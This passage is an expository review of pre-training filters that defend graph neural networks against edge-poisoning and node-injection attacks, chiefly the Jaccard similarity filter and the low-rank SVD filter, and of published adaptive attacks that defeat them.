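# Filtering edges and training data before learning: how these defences work and how they fare against attackers who know them

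## Graph neural networks, poisoned graphs and what a filter does

Filtering defences protect a machine-learning model by cleaning its data before the model learns from it. Much of that data comes from outside, and an attacker who can change it can damage the trained model. A filter removes or alters data that fits a rule about what tampering looks like. The rule might pick out edges between very unlike nodes of a graph, or training examples far from all the others in their class. Filters exist for both ordinary training sets and graphs, and the best-known ones protect graph neural networks (GNNs), which classify the nodes of a graph by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours.

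Links are often easy to forge. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a credit-scoring network, where a fraudster can evade the fraud-detection model by faking connections to several high-credit customers.

### From a citation graph to a prediction

The usual test problem is a citation graph, in which each node is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation link, and each paper's class is its topic. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every paper, with a 1 where a link joins two papers and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has a row for every paper and a column for every word in a fixed vocabulary. In the simplest version, a 1 means that the paper contains the word. The model is given the topics of a few papers and has to predict the rest. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and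 Welling, 2016) used 20 labelled papers per topic, but trained the model on the words and links of every paper, including the test papers. This is called transductive learning.

Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the standard GNN and the undefended baseline in most of the tests that follow. With two layers it reads:

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â · X · W₀ ) · W₁ )

The innermost product, X · W₀, turns each paper's words into a shorter list of numbers, using weights W₀ that the model learns. Multiplying by Â replaces each paper's list with a weighted sum over the paper itself and its neighbours. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, a second round multiplies by weights W₁ and again by Â, and softmax converts the result into a probability for each topic. Â is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself and the link between nodes i and j weighted by 1/√(dᵢdⱼ),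 where dᵢ counts node i's neighbours plus itself. After two rounds, the prediction for a paper depends on everything within two links of it.

A small example shows what one false edge does. Suppose paper v has links to two others, which are also linked to each other, and all three contain the word "neuron" but not the word "theorem", so each has the features (1, 0). Every d is 3, every weight is 1/3, and the first round of mixing leaves v at (1, 0). An attacker now links v to one member of a similar trio whose papers all have the features (0, 1). Both v and its new neighbour now have d = 4. In the sum for v, the paper itself has weight 1/4, each old neighbour 1/√12 or about 0.29, and the new neighbour 1/4, so v moves to (0.83, 0.25). If the attacker also links v to the other two members of the second trio, the three false edges together move it to (0.64, 0.61), almost an even mixture. If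 v had instead belonged to a cluster of 21 papers, all linked to one another, the first false edge would have moved it only to (0.98, 0.11).

Mixing a node's features with its neighbours' normally helps because joined nodes tend to share a class or have similar features (homophily), but it also makes the model vulnerable to attack. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trace the weakness of GCNs to their reliance on the nearest neighbours. They found that the attacks of the time worked mainly by adding edges to nodes with different features.

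Most results on graph filters come from two citation graphs, Cora ML and Citeseer. Both are small, and each exists in several versions under the same name. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) uses a larger version of Cora ML than *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023), the main study of attacks aimed at specific graph defences.

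| Graph | Version used by | Nodes | Edges | Words | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Kipf and Welling | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 |
| Cora ML | Zügner and Günnemann | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 |
| Cora ML | Mujkanovic and colleagues | 2,485 | 5,069 | 1,433 | 7 |
| Citeseer | Kipf and Welling | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 |
| Citeseer | Zügner and Günnemann | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3,703 | 6 |
| Citeseer | Mujkanovic and colleagues | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3,703 | 6 |

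The smaller Cora ML is probably a connected piece of the original Cora, judging by its vocabulary. Error rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even for datasets with the same name. In the versions used by Mujkanovic and colleagues, about 80% of the edges in Cora ML and 74% of those in Citeseer join papers on the same topic, and the average paper has about four neighbours or fewer. Larger graphs are rare in this literature because many attacks and defences do not scale. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), only three of the seven attacks tried on a graph of 169,343 nodes finished within 120 hours.

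### What the attacker may change, and when

An attack on the structure of a graph flips entries of A. Changing a 0 to a 1 links two unconnected papers, and changing a 1 to a 0 deletes a link. The budget, Δ, is the maximum number of edges the attacker may add or delete. Since each edge appears twice in A, the clean matrix A and the tampered matrix Ã may differ in at most 2Δ entries. Attackers can also alter X, but few graph defences address this.

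A local attack targets the prediction for one chosen node, while a global attack targets accuracy over the whole test set. Global budgets are usually a share of all edges, and local budgets a share of the target's degree, which is its number of neighbours. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested global budgets of up to 15% of the edges and local budgets of up to 200% of the degree. In their version of Cora ML, a global budget of 5% allows 253 edge flips, while a local budget of 100% allows four flips against a paper with four neighbours.

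Timing matters more to a filter than the choice of target. In an evasion attack the model has finished training on the clean graph, and the attacker changes the graph on which it makes predictions. In a poisoning attack the change comes first and the defender trains on the tampered graph. The attacker then faces a problem with two levels:

choose Ã within the budget to maximise L_attack( f(Ã, X; θ̂), y ),

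where θ̂ is the θ that minimises L_train( f(Ã, X; θ), y )

Here f is the model, θ is all its weights, y is the true topics, and L_attack and L_train are the attacker's and defender's losses, which may be different functions. The second line is the defender's training, which uses the graph the attacker has already modified. For evasion, the second line uses the clean A, so θ̂ is a constant.

Both attacks have to search a huge set of discrete choices. A graph of 2,485 nodes has 3,086,370 pairs that an attacker could flip, and nearly five trillion ways to choose two of them. An evasion attacker can check a candidate graph by running the finished model once, but a poisoning attacker has to train a model on each candidate because every flip changes the weights. To compute an exact gradient, the poisoning attacker also has to backpropagate through every step of that training.

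Poisoning attacks are harder to compute than evasion attacks but can do as much damage. Against a GCN on Cora, Ngo and colleagues found that a single flip by the attack Nettack caused the misclassification of 29.6% of chosen nodes in the evasion setting and 33.5% in the poisoning setting. An experiment by Zügner and Günnemann, who altered 25% of the edges in Cora ML, helps to explain why. A GCN trained on the clean graph had an accuracy of 0.85 on that graph and 0.83 on the poisoned one, while a GCN trained on the poisoned graph had an accuracy of only 0.52 even on the clean graph. The damage was in the weights, so cleaning the graph after training would not have repaired it.

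### Nettack, Metattack and projected gradient descent

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, a local attack. Nettack replaces the GCN with a simplified version that has no ReLU step, computes how far each permitted change would push the target towards a wrong class, makes the best change and repeats until the budget runs out. With a budget of the target's degree plus two, covering changes to both edges and words, it cut the share of target papers that a retrained GCN classified correctly on Cora ML from 90% to 1%.

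Zügner and Günnemann's Metattack is a global poisoning attack. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, computes the gradient of the loss after training with respect to every entry, uses these gradients to score the entries, flips the one with the highest score and repeats. Changing 5% of the edges raised the error of a GCN on Cora ML from 16.6% to 24.5%.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) adapted projected gradient descent to edge flips in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. The attack assigns every possible flip a number between 0 and 1. At each step, it moves all the numbers together along the gradient of the attacker's loss, then projects them back so that their sum stays within the budget. At the end, it uses the numbers as probabilities to sample a batch of graphs in which each flip is either made or not, and keeps the most damaging graph within the budget.

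About 80% of the edge flips that Metattack chose on Cora ML were insertions, and 71% of all its flips were new edges between papers on different topics. Edge filters rely on this pattern, but it accounts for only part of the damage. Zügner and Günnemann also tested an attack that used every true label to delete random links within topics and insert random links across them. With the same budget, it raised the error to only 18.0%.

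Nettack and Metattack also had to keep the graph's degree distribution almost unchanged to hide the tampering. Later tests often drop this condition. Mujkanovic and colleagues did so because it had hardly reduced the attacks' damage in earlier work, and they regard it as a weak extra defence.

### The filter

A filter is a function g that the defender applies before learning, so that the model receives g(A, X) in place of A and X. If an attacker has already altered the graph, the defender computes g(Ã, X) and trains the model on the result. The filter of Wu and colleagues, for example, deletes every edge between two papers whose word lists barely overlap and changes nothing else. Other filters return fractional edge weights instead of zeros and ones. A filter that is itself a trained model is called a purifier.

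Because g runs before the classifier, the defender can keep using an ordinary GCN. However, g normally gets no feedback from the classifier, and, as Jin and colleagues observe, it may delete genuine edges. A link between different topics is weak evidence of forgery, because about a fifth of the genuine links in the smaller Cora ML dataset cross topics.

Several other defences resemble filters. A detector, for example, flags suspicious nodes or edges, using methods such as link prediction or outlier detection, but does not change the data. It becomes part of a filter when the defender deletes what it flags.

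Some networks reduce the weight of edges internally. GNNGuard, a modified GCN, compares the two nodes joined by each edge in every layer, using the representations computed so far. Which edges count as suspicious therefore depends on the network's learned weights, so the defender has no single cleaned graph to give to another model. ProGNN is a borderline case, since it alternates between adjusting the graph and adjusting the network's weights. Jin and colleagues class it with the methods that repair the graph, as do Mujkanovic and colleagues.

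Robust training changes how the model learns its weights. In the adversarial training of Xu and colleagues, the defender repeatedly finds the edge flips that hurt the current weights most, then updates the weights to perform well despite them. This suits evasion better than poisoning. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that the procedure needs a clean graph to start from, and that starting from a poisoned one may even reinforce the attack.

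### What the attacker knows

An attacker may know the data (A, X and the training labels), the model and its weights, and the filter. The standard terms cover only the data and the model. A white-box attacker knows both. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model's weights, and trains a substitute model to attack. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the labels, and can at most query the model for its outputs. Nettack and Metattack in their original form are gray-box attacks on undefended networks. When used against a filtered model, they are transfer attacks, meaning that the attacker built them against a different model.

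A worst-case test gives the attacker all of this knowledge, including knowledge of the filter, because a failed attack may show only that the attacker was badly informed. A successful attack within a given budget puts an upper limit on the defence's robustness, and a stronger attack gives a tighter limit. An attack that uses knowledge of the defence is called adaptive.

Real attackers may know much less. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore consider transfer attacks relevant to practical security. Ngo and colleagues say the white-box assumption is often unrealistic and base their benchmark on gray-box attackers.

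Hiding part of the graph from an attacker gives limited protection. Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only the part of Cora ML nearest the target. With 10% of the graph, it could still do significant damage by changing the target's own links, but it needed about 75% when it had to act through other nodes. Metattack, given a subgraph with 30% of the nodes and a budget of 10% of the edges, still raised the GCN's error on Cora ML from 16.6% to 21.2%.

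Those experiments did not include a filter, so they don't show how much not knowing the filter would hinder an attacker. When g is a short fixed rule, an attacker who knows it can easily use that knowledge by running a copy on any candidate graph and seeing which planted edges survive.

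## Filters that cut edges between dissimilar nodes

The best-known edge filter is also one of the simplest. It deletes an edge if the features of the two nodes it connects have too little in common, as measured by the Jaccard score, a standard way of comparing two sets. Wu and colleagues proposed the filter in 2019, in the paper that traced the weakness of GCNs to their reliance on the nearest neighbours. Later papers usually call the filter and the network together GCN-Jaccard or Jaccard-GCN.

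### How the Jaccard filter works

For two papers u and v in a citation graph, let M₁₁ be the number of words that both contain, M₁₀ the number that only u contains and M₀₁ the number that only v contains. The score is

J(u, v) = M₁₁ / (M₀₁ + M₁₀ + M₁₁),

which is the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the two papers together. It is 0 if the papers share nothing and 1 if their word lists are identical. Words missing from both papers do not count. If they did, almost any two papers would look alike, because each contains only a small part of the vocabulary.

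Suppose u contains "neuron", "layer", "gradient" and "memory", and v contains "neuron", "layer" and "kernel". They share two of the five distinct words, so J(u, v) = 2/5 = 0.4. A third paper, w, contains "theorem", "proof" and "lemma". It shares no words with u, so J(u, w) = 0/7 = 0.

The defender sets a threshold and deletes every edge whose score is at or below it. Wu and colleagues set the threshold at 0, so their filter deleted only edges between papers with no word in common. In the example, the filter would keep a link from u to v and delete a link from u to w. The defender then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. The filter is fast because it checks each edge only once. It added 7.52 seconds to the training time on one of their graphs and 3.79 seconds on the other. It never adds an edge, so it cannot restore a genuine link that an attacker has deleted.

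The Jaccard score needs features that are either present or absent. For numerical features, defenders use cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two nodes' feature vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It ranges from -1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

### The case for the filter

The filter began as a faster substitute for a defence that learns a weight for every edge. Wu and colleagues tested that defence on one paper that a GCN misclassified with a confidence of 0.998 after an attack by Nettack. When they retrained the GCN on the attacked graph with learnable edge weights, it classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912, and it gave low weights to most of the edges whose endpoints had no words in common. Around this paper, every edge with a score of 0 came from the attack. These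 results suggested that deleting such edges before training could give the same benefit without the extra weights.

The argument for cutting edges between dissimilar nodes has three premises: attackers mostly add edges, they add them between dissimilar nodes, and clean graphs contain few such edges.

There is good evidence that attackers mostly add edges. Wu and colleagues found that the attacks they examined tended to add edges rather than remove them, and most of Metattack's edge changes were also additions.

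They also found that the new edges joined dissimilar papers. For papers that the GCN had classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8, an attack greatly increased the number of neighbours with low Jaccard scores. In one example, Nettack attacked a paper with three neighbours. It cut the link to one with a score of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

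The evidence that clean graphs contain few such edges is less direct. Wu and colleagues write that a clean graph may have a small number of edges with a score of 0, but give no count. They rely instead on the finding that deleting these edges did little harm. With the filter, a GCN's accuracy on clean data went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. These figures exclude runs with unusually low accuracy.

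To test the defence, they chose 40 papers from each graph: the ten that the GCN classified with the highest scores, the ten with the lowest, and twenty at random. They attacked each paper with Nettack and with three methods that follow the network's gradient. FGSM and JSMA came from research on image classifiers, and IG-JSMA was their own improvement on JSMA. After each attack, they retrained the GCN on the altered graph, with and without the filter. Their Cora ML graph has the same number of papers and links as Kipf and Welling's Cora.

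| Attack | Cora ML, no filter | Cora ML, filter | Citeseer, no filter | Citeseer, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 0.825 |
| JSMA | 0 | 0.775 | 0.05 | 0.775 |
| Nettack | 0.025 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | 0.750 | 0.025 | 0.800 |

The numbers are the share of the 40 papers that the GCN still classified correctly. Under Nettack on Cora ML, the GCN got one paper right without the filter and 24 with it. This is a large gain for a defence that takes a few seconds and barely lowers accuracy on clean data.

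Wu and colleagues inferred that all the attacks target similar edges and that the defence does not depend on which attack is used. However, all four attacks chose their edges to fool an undefended GCN, without accounting for the filter. Their agreement shows which edges an attacker prefers when nothing discourages links between dissimilar papers, but it is little evidence of what the attacker would do if those links were useless.

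### Attacks that stay above the threshold

An attacker who knows the rule can score every possible edge, discard those the filter would delete and search among the rest. In the earlier example, suppose a fourth paper, x, contains "theorem", "proof" and "memory". It is on the same topic as w but shares "memory" with u, so J(u, x) = 1/6, or about 0.17. The filter keeps a link from u to x, and this link still mixes words from the wrong topic into u's features.

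A rough calculation gives an idea of how much choice the attacker has left. The standard copy of Cora has 49,216 ones in its feature matrix, or about 18 words for each of its 2,708 papers. Suppose that every paper contains exactly 18 of the 1,433 words in the vocabulary, and that its words are a random draw, independent of its topic and of all other papers. The chance that two papers share no word is then

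C(1415, 18) / C(1433, 18) ≈ 0.80,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. The other 20% of pairs share at least one word and pass a threshold of 0. In the version of Cora ML with 2,485 papers, roughly 2,000 papers are on a different topic from a typical target, so about 400 of them remain available to the attacker. A local attack needs only a handful of them.

The defender can raise the threshold, and the same calculation shows the effect:

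| Threshold | Shared words needed to pass | Share of pairs that pass | Endpoints left out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | about 400 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 2% | about 40 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.005% | fewer than 1 |

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the independence assumption is wrong in two ways. Some words are much more common than others, which makes overlaps more frequent than calculated. But papers on different topics tend to use different words, which makes overlaps between them rarer.

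Even if a threshold of 0.1 did shut out nearly all papers on other topics, it would also remove edges to genuine neighbours, since these can have low scores too. In Wu and colleagues' example, the neighbour that Nettack cut off had a score of 0.113, though they describe it as similar to the target. *PEANUT* (2026), which introduces a new attack on GNNs, tests the Jaccard filter on Cora with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05. The higher threshold removed more of the attack's edges, but it also removed many original ones and reduced accuracy on the clean graph.

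Mujkanovic and colleagues built attacks that account for the filter's threshold, and the first working version took them about half an hour. They restricted Nettack to edges that the filter would keep. They made the same change to a brute-force attack, which tries each edge flip around the target and its neighbours, makes the most damaging one and repeats. Their gradient-based attacks needed no change, because an edge that the filter deletes has a gradient of zero.

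As expected, the attacks on Jaccard-GCN picked pairs of papers with non-zero scores, but the pairs were on different topics just as often as in attacks on a plain GCN. The filter had made the attacker choose papers with a word in common, and enough of these pairs were on different topics for the attack to work as before. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that the Jaccard score is not suited to filtering out edges between classes. Of the seven defences they compared, two kept some advantage over a plain GCN in some settings, but Jaccard-GCN did not.

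The 2019 argument therefore fails because it assumes that attackers add edges between dissimilar nodes. Attackers at the time did this, but they did not have to. The claim that attackers mostly add edges rather than remove them has held up better. Even in the adaptive attacks of Mujkanovic and colleagues, most flips were insertions for every defence they studied.

Cora ML and Citeseer are small, and their features are word lists. To see whether the result holds on a larger graph with numerical features, Mujkanovic and colleagues built a version of the filter that uses cosine similarity and tested it on a citation graph of 169,343 arXiv papers. This graph has about 14.3 billion possible edges, too many for an ordinary gradient attack, so their attack worked on a random block of one million possible edges at a time. After each step, it kept the edges that looked most useful and replaced the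 others with a new random selection. It did this for 200 rounds, then ran 50 more rounds on the best block it had found.

The cosine filter gave some protection against an attack that did not take it into account. Against the adaptive attack, the filter did slightly worse than a GCN with no defence. The experiment used only one random seed, so the small deficit may be noise, but the filter had lost its earlier advantage.

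### Attackers who also write the features

The attackers described so far could choose which papers to link, but could not change the papers' words. In a social network, an attacker can rarely edit the links between other people's accounts, but can open new accounts, fill in their profiles and send requests to strangers. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (Gu, Li and Chen, 2022) cites an experiment in which 102 automated accounts sent friend requests on Facebook. Almost 20% of users were willing to accept a total stranger, and about 60% accepted a stranger with one mutual friend.

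A node injection attack adds fake nodes to the graph, gives them features and links them to real nodes. Because the attacker chooses these features, a similarity filter should be easy to evade. With a threshold of 0, a fake paper with 17 words from the wrong topic and one word from the target's list would pass.

Early injection attacks did not take advantage of this, and similarity filters stopped them easily. These attacks adjust a fake node's features step by step to disrupt the target's classification as much as possible. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved, for a simplified GCN and under assumptions about the features, that each step leaves the fake node no more similar to its target than before. In practice the similarity keeps falling, and the cosine similarity can end up below zero. A filter that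 deletes only edges with a similarity of zero or less can then remove all the fake links and keep most of the genuine ones. Injection attacks can therefore do less damage than edge flips to a filtered network, although they do more to an undefended one.

The remedy for the attacker is to reward similarity during the attack. Instead of maximising L_attack alone, the attacker maximises

L_attack + λ · (average of h_u over all fake nodes u),

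where h_u is the cosine similarity between the features of u and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

h_u = cos( X_u, Σⱼ Xⱼ / √(dⱼ d_u) ).

The sum runs over the neighbours j of u, and d is the number of neighbours of a node. The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to similarity. With λ = 0 this is the old attack. As λ grows, the fake nodes resemble their neighbours more, which makes it harder for the filter to separate them, but the attack becomes somewhat weaker against a network without a filter.

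Chen and colleagues tested the new objective with several injection attacks. The attacker could not see the target networks' design or weights, and prepared each evasion attack on an ordinary three-layer GCN. The filters tested were GNNGuard and faster models on the same principle, all of which compare nodes inside the network. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of whichever filter did best. The basic attack here, PGD, links the fake nodes at random and then optimises their features. The last column is for a network that ignores links and classifies each node by its own features.

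| Graph | No attack | PGD | PGD with similarity term | Strongest attack with similarity term | Network without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.74 | 83.08 | 52.60 | 42.18 | 61.75 |
| Citeseer | 74.85 | 74.70 | 69.05 | 60.91 | 65.55 |
| Computers (products) | 93.17 | 84.91 | 79.33 | 74.77 | 84.14 |
| arXiv | 70.77 | 68.18 | 55.38 | 45.59 | 52.49 |

On Cora, the basic attack lowered the best filter's accuracy by less than three percentage points. Adding the similarity term to the attack increased the drop to 33 points. On all four graphs, the strongest attack made the best filter less accurate than the network that ignores links.

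The attacker in these tests knew much less than the attacker in the work of Mujkanovic and colleagues. It did not have the filter, the threshold or the network, and only had to guess that the defender might distrust links between dissimilar nodes. Keeping the threshold secret would therefore have helped little.

Some other defences in the same experiment did better. Chen and colleagues also tested models that added layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal values on a common scale, and a fast form of adversarial training. On Cora, the best of these models stayed at least 75.25% accurate under every attack. However, the new objective targets the similarity rule, and the attacks were not designed to exploit weaknesses in these additions.

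The attack in *GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) was designed to make fake nodes look ordinary, and it got past the Jaccard filter without targeting it. Each fake paper gets a random topic and as many words as the average real paper, chosen from the most common words in that topic. It gets as many links as a randomly chosen real paper, up to twice the average. A genetic algorithm then looks for the most damaging papers on other topics to link it to. The algorithm starts with many random sets of links, recombines and alters them, and keeps those that cause the most errors in a simple undefended network.

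In this poisoning attack, when fake papers made up 5% of Cora, the accuracy of a GCN fell from 83.60% to 77.25% without the Jaccard filter and from 83.55% to 78.35% with it. The filter reduced the loss by about one point out of six on Cora, and by about a quarter of a point on Citeseer. On Cora ML and Pubmed, where this study used numerical features and a cosine filter, the defended and undefended networks finished within 0.15 points of each other. The filters probably helped so little because the most common words in one topic also occur in many papers on other topics, so a fake paper made of common words shares some words with almost any other paper.

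### What the filter costs

A similarity filter needs features to compare, and some graphs have none. Polblogs, another standard test graph, consists of 1,490 political blogs and the links between them, with no information about each blog. Wu and colleagues gave each blog a single feature that no other blog had so that they could run a GCN on the graph. This makes every Jaccard score 0, so the filter would delete all the edges. Wu and colleagues used Polblogs to test their attack but not to test the filter.

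When nodes have features, the accuracy a filter loses on clean data depends on how many genuine edges join dissimilar nodes. The loss is small on the usual citation graphs. Gu and colleagues measured the accuracy of a GCN on clean data with and without the Jaccard filter. The filter reduced accuracy from 71.15% to 71.09% on Citeseer, from 83.35% to 83.30% on Cora and from 86.39% to 85.54% on Cora ML. A cosine filter had almost exactly the same effect.

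They also showed that a filter which deletes little protects little. In another of their experiments, a GCN had an accuracy of 86.17% on the clean graph and 56.21% after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. They compared three versions of the Jaccard filter:

| Version of the filter | Clean graph | After Metattack |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 86.17 | 56.21 |
| Delete edges below a threshold | 85.43 | 58.72 |
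| Delete a fixed percentage of edges, lowest scores first | 84.85 | 67.19 |
| Delete edges below a threshold, but keep the graph connected | 86.12 | 57.83 |

The fixed-percentage version gained eleven points under attack and lost more than one on clean data. Keeping the graph connected removed nearly all of the ordinary threshold's loss on clean data, but also about a third of its gain under attack. Metattack did not take any of these filters into account, yet the ordinary threshold recovered only 2.5 of the 30 points lost.

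These filters should do more harm on graphs with low homophily, where most edges join nodes of different classes and links between dissimilar nodes are normal. *Towards Robust Graph Structural Learning Beyond Homophily via Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (2024) warns that the Jaccard filter, GNNGuard and ProGNN all depend heavily on homophily and may not suit such graphs. *GARNET* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection and tests two of these defences on Chameleon and Squirrel, graphs of linked Wikipedia articles with homophily scores of 0.23 and 0.22, compared with 0.80 for Cora.

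On Chameleon, an undefended network was 71.46% accurate on clean data and 66.26% accurate under Nettack. With GNNGuard, the figures were 64.87% and 62.21%, and with ProGNN, 58.80% and 57.07%. Both defences did worse on clean data than the undefended network did under attack. The pattern on Squirrel was similar.

That test did not include the Jaccard filter, so it is only indirect evidence about that filter. Deng and colleagues blame the homophily assumption for ProGNN's poor results. They suggest that GNNGuard did poorly because, on such graphs, it also uses descriptions of the links around each node, which an attack can corrupt.

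They did test the Jaccard filter on two large graphs, and there the cost was plain. On the arXiv graph, it reduced the accuracy of a GCN on clean data from 70.74% to 67.77%, in return for a gain of one or two points under attack. On a graph of 2.4 million products, the filter made things worse in every condition:

| Product graph | GCN | GCN with Jaccard filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.68 | 72.95 |
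| Attack with a budget of 25% | 64.70 | 60.90 |
| Attack with a budget of 50% | 62.71 | 58.84 |

The product graph has a homophily score of 0.81, about the same as Cora's. A graph can therefore have mostly same-class links and still be unsuitable for the filter. The filter compares nodes by their features rather than their classes, so it works only if genuine neighbours have similar features.

The problem also appears in graphs that change over time. *LoReTTA* (2025) describes a poisoning attack on such graphs and tests several filters against it, including one based on cosine similarity. The tests used records of interactions on Wikipedia and in an online student community. In most cases, the network performed worse with a filter than under the attack alone. The paper attributes this to the filters deleting many true edges along with the false ones.

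### Similarity filters since 2025

Seven years after publication, the Jaccard filter is still in use, mainly as a baseline for new defences. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compares it with a plain GCN under Metattack on four citation graphs and under projected gradient descent on three. The filter raised accuracy in six of the seven cases, by 1.6 to 6.3 points. The largest gain was on Citeseer under Metattack, where accuracy rose from 63.2% to 69.5%. In the seventh case, projected gradient descent on Pubmed, the filter reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 73.8%. These gains are far below those of 2019, though the comparison is loose because each 2019 attack targeted a single paper in the graph.

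*Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) proposes a new edge filter and compares it with the Jaccard filter and nine other models under random changes, Nettack, Metattack and two other general-purpose attacks. The paper gives no results for the Jaccard filter on Polblogs. On another graph, the Jaccard filter reduced clean accuracy from 83.65% to 82.69% and made almost no difference against random changes.

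Ngo and colleagues include Jaccard-GCN in their benchmark. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) includes a baseline backdoor defence that filters out edges between dissimilar nodes.

None of the attacks named in the two 2026 accuracy comparisons is designed to choose edges that a similarity filter would keep. The results therefore cannot show how the filter would fare against an attacker who runs the same similarity check before choosing each edge. They are useful to a defender who expects an attacker with a standard tool and no knowledge of the filter. For that defender, a few points of accuracy may be worth a few seconds of computing if the filter does little harm on the clean graph.

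## Filters that keep only a low-rank version of the graph

The Jaccard filter judges each link by the features of the two nodes it joins. *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, 2020) proposed another well-known filter, a defence against Nettack that uses the pattern of links across the whole graph. It rebuilds the adjacency matrix from its few largest singular values and their vectors, on the assumption that the attacker's changes are in the part it discards. Later papers call it GCN-SVD or SVD-GCN. Unlike the Jaccard filter, it also works on graphs whose nodes have no features, such as Polblogs.

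### Truncated singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

For an adjacency matrix, each u and v is a list with one number per node. The product uvᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v. The singular value σ is the strength of this pattern, and the patterns are ordered from strongest to weakest. The rank of the matrix is the number of patterns with σ above zero.

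Truncation keeps the first r patterns and drops the others. The result, A_r, is the closest matrix to A among all matrices of rank r or less, measured by the sum of squared differences between their entries.

In a graph of seven papers, one paper, the hub, is linked to four others, the leaves, which have no other links. The other two papers are linked only to each other. The singular values of this graph are 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The two patterns of strength 2 describe the star formed by the hub and its leaves, and the two of strength 1 describe the separate pair. Truncation at rank 2 keeps the star unchanged and deletes the link between the pair.

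Truncating the adjacency matrix of a real graph turns most entries into fractions, some of them negative, and gives a small weight to pairs of papers that were never linked. The 2,485-paper version of Cora ML has 10,138 ones in its adjacency matrix, two for each link, while its truncated version is a dense table of more than six million numbers. Deng and colleagues point out that such dense matrices make the method impractical for large graphs.

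Researchers often call the strong patterns low-frequency and the weak ones high-frequency, by analogy with images, where broad shapes have low frequencies and fine detail has high ones. Entezari and colleagues call changes to the weak patterns "high-rank", because those patterns come late when ordered from strongest to weakest.

### The rank-10 filter and its results

The idea follows earlier work in image classification, which used JPEG compression to remove adversarial noise from the high frequencies of a picture. Entezari and colleagues compared the singular values of graphs before and after an attack by Nettack and found that the attack altered the small ones but barely changed the large ones. They attributed this to Nettack affecting only a few nodes, which should have little effect on the graph as a whole.

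The filter replaces both the adjacency matrix A and the feature matrix X with rank-10 approximations, and the defender then retrains a GCN on the result. Of the ranks tested (5, 10, 15 and 50), rank 10 worked best.

To test it, they chose 40 target nodes in each of five random splits of the data, much as Wu and colleagues did. Nettack could change both links and features. The table gives the share of targets the network classified correctly.

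| | Citeseer | Cora ML | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean graph | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| GCN, Nettack | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| GCN with filter, clean graph | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| GCN with filter, Nettack | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

On Citeseer, the filter raised accuracy under attack from 0.02 to 0.64 but lowered accuracy on the clean graph by three points. Clean accuracy fell by six points on the other two graphs. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy on clean Cora rises as the filter keeps more patterns. They conclude that a low rank removes genuine structure along with the attack, since even at rank 50 the filtered graph has about a hundredth of the clean graph's rank.

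The filter did much less against Metattack, which spreads its changes over the whole graph. Alchihabi, En and Guo (2023), in *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks*, give the following accuracies on Cora, in per cent:

| Edges changed by Metattack | GCN | Low-rank filter | Jaccard filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| 5% | 76.5 | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| 10% | 70.3 | 71.4 | 75.1 |
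| 15% | 65.1 | 66.6 | 71.0 |
| 20% | 59.5 | 58.9 | 65.7 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 52.0 | 60.8 |

Metattack was not adapted to either filter. Even so, the low-rank filter gained less than two points over a plain GCN at budgets from 5% to 15%, and nothing at 20%. The Jaccard filter did better at every budget. At 20%, Metattack changes about a thousand edges, so the argument about a faint trace no longer applies.

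### The argument from size

Entezari and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why Nettack's changes should disappear. Let δA be the difference between the attacked and clean adjacency matrices. If the attacker adds or removes n edges, all at one target node, δA has the form of a star with n leaves. Its largest singular value is √n, which is 2 for the star with four leaves.

The filter discards every pattern weaker than σ_r, the r-th singular value of the graph. Entezari and colleagues infer that the attack vanishes if √n < σ_r. Nettack's budget is n = d + 2, where d is the target's degree, so the condition becomes

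d < σ_r² − 2.

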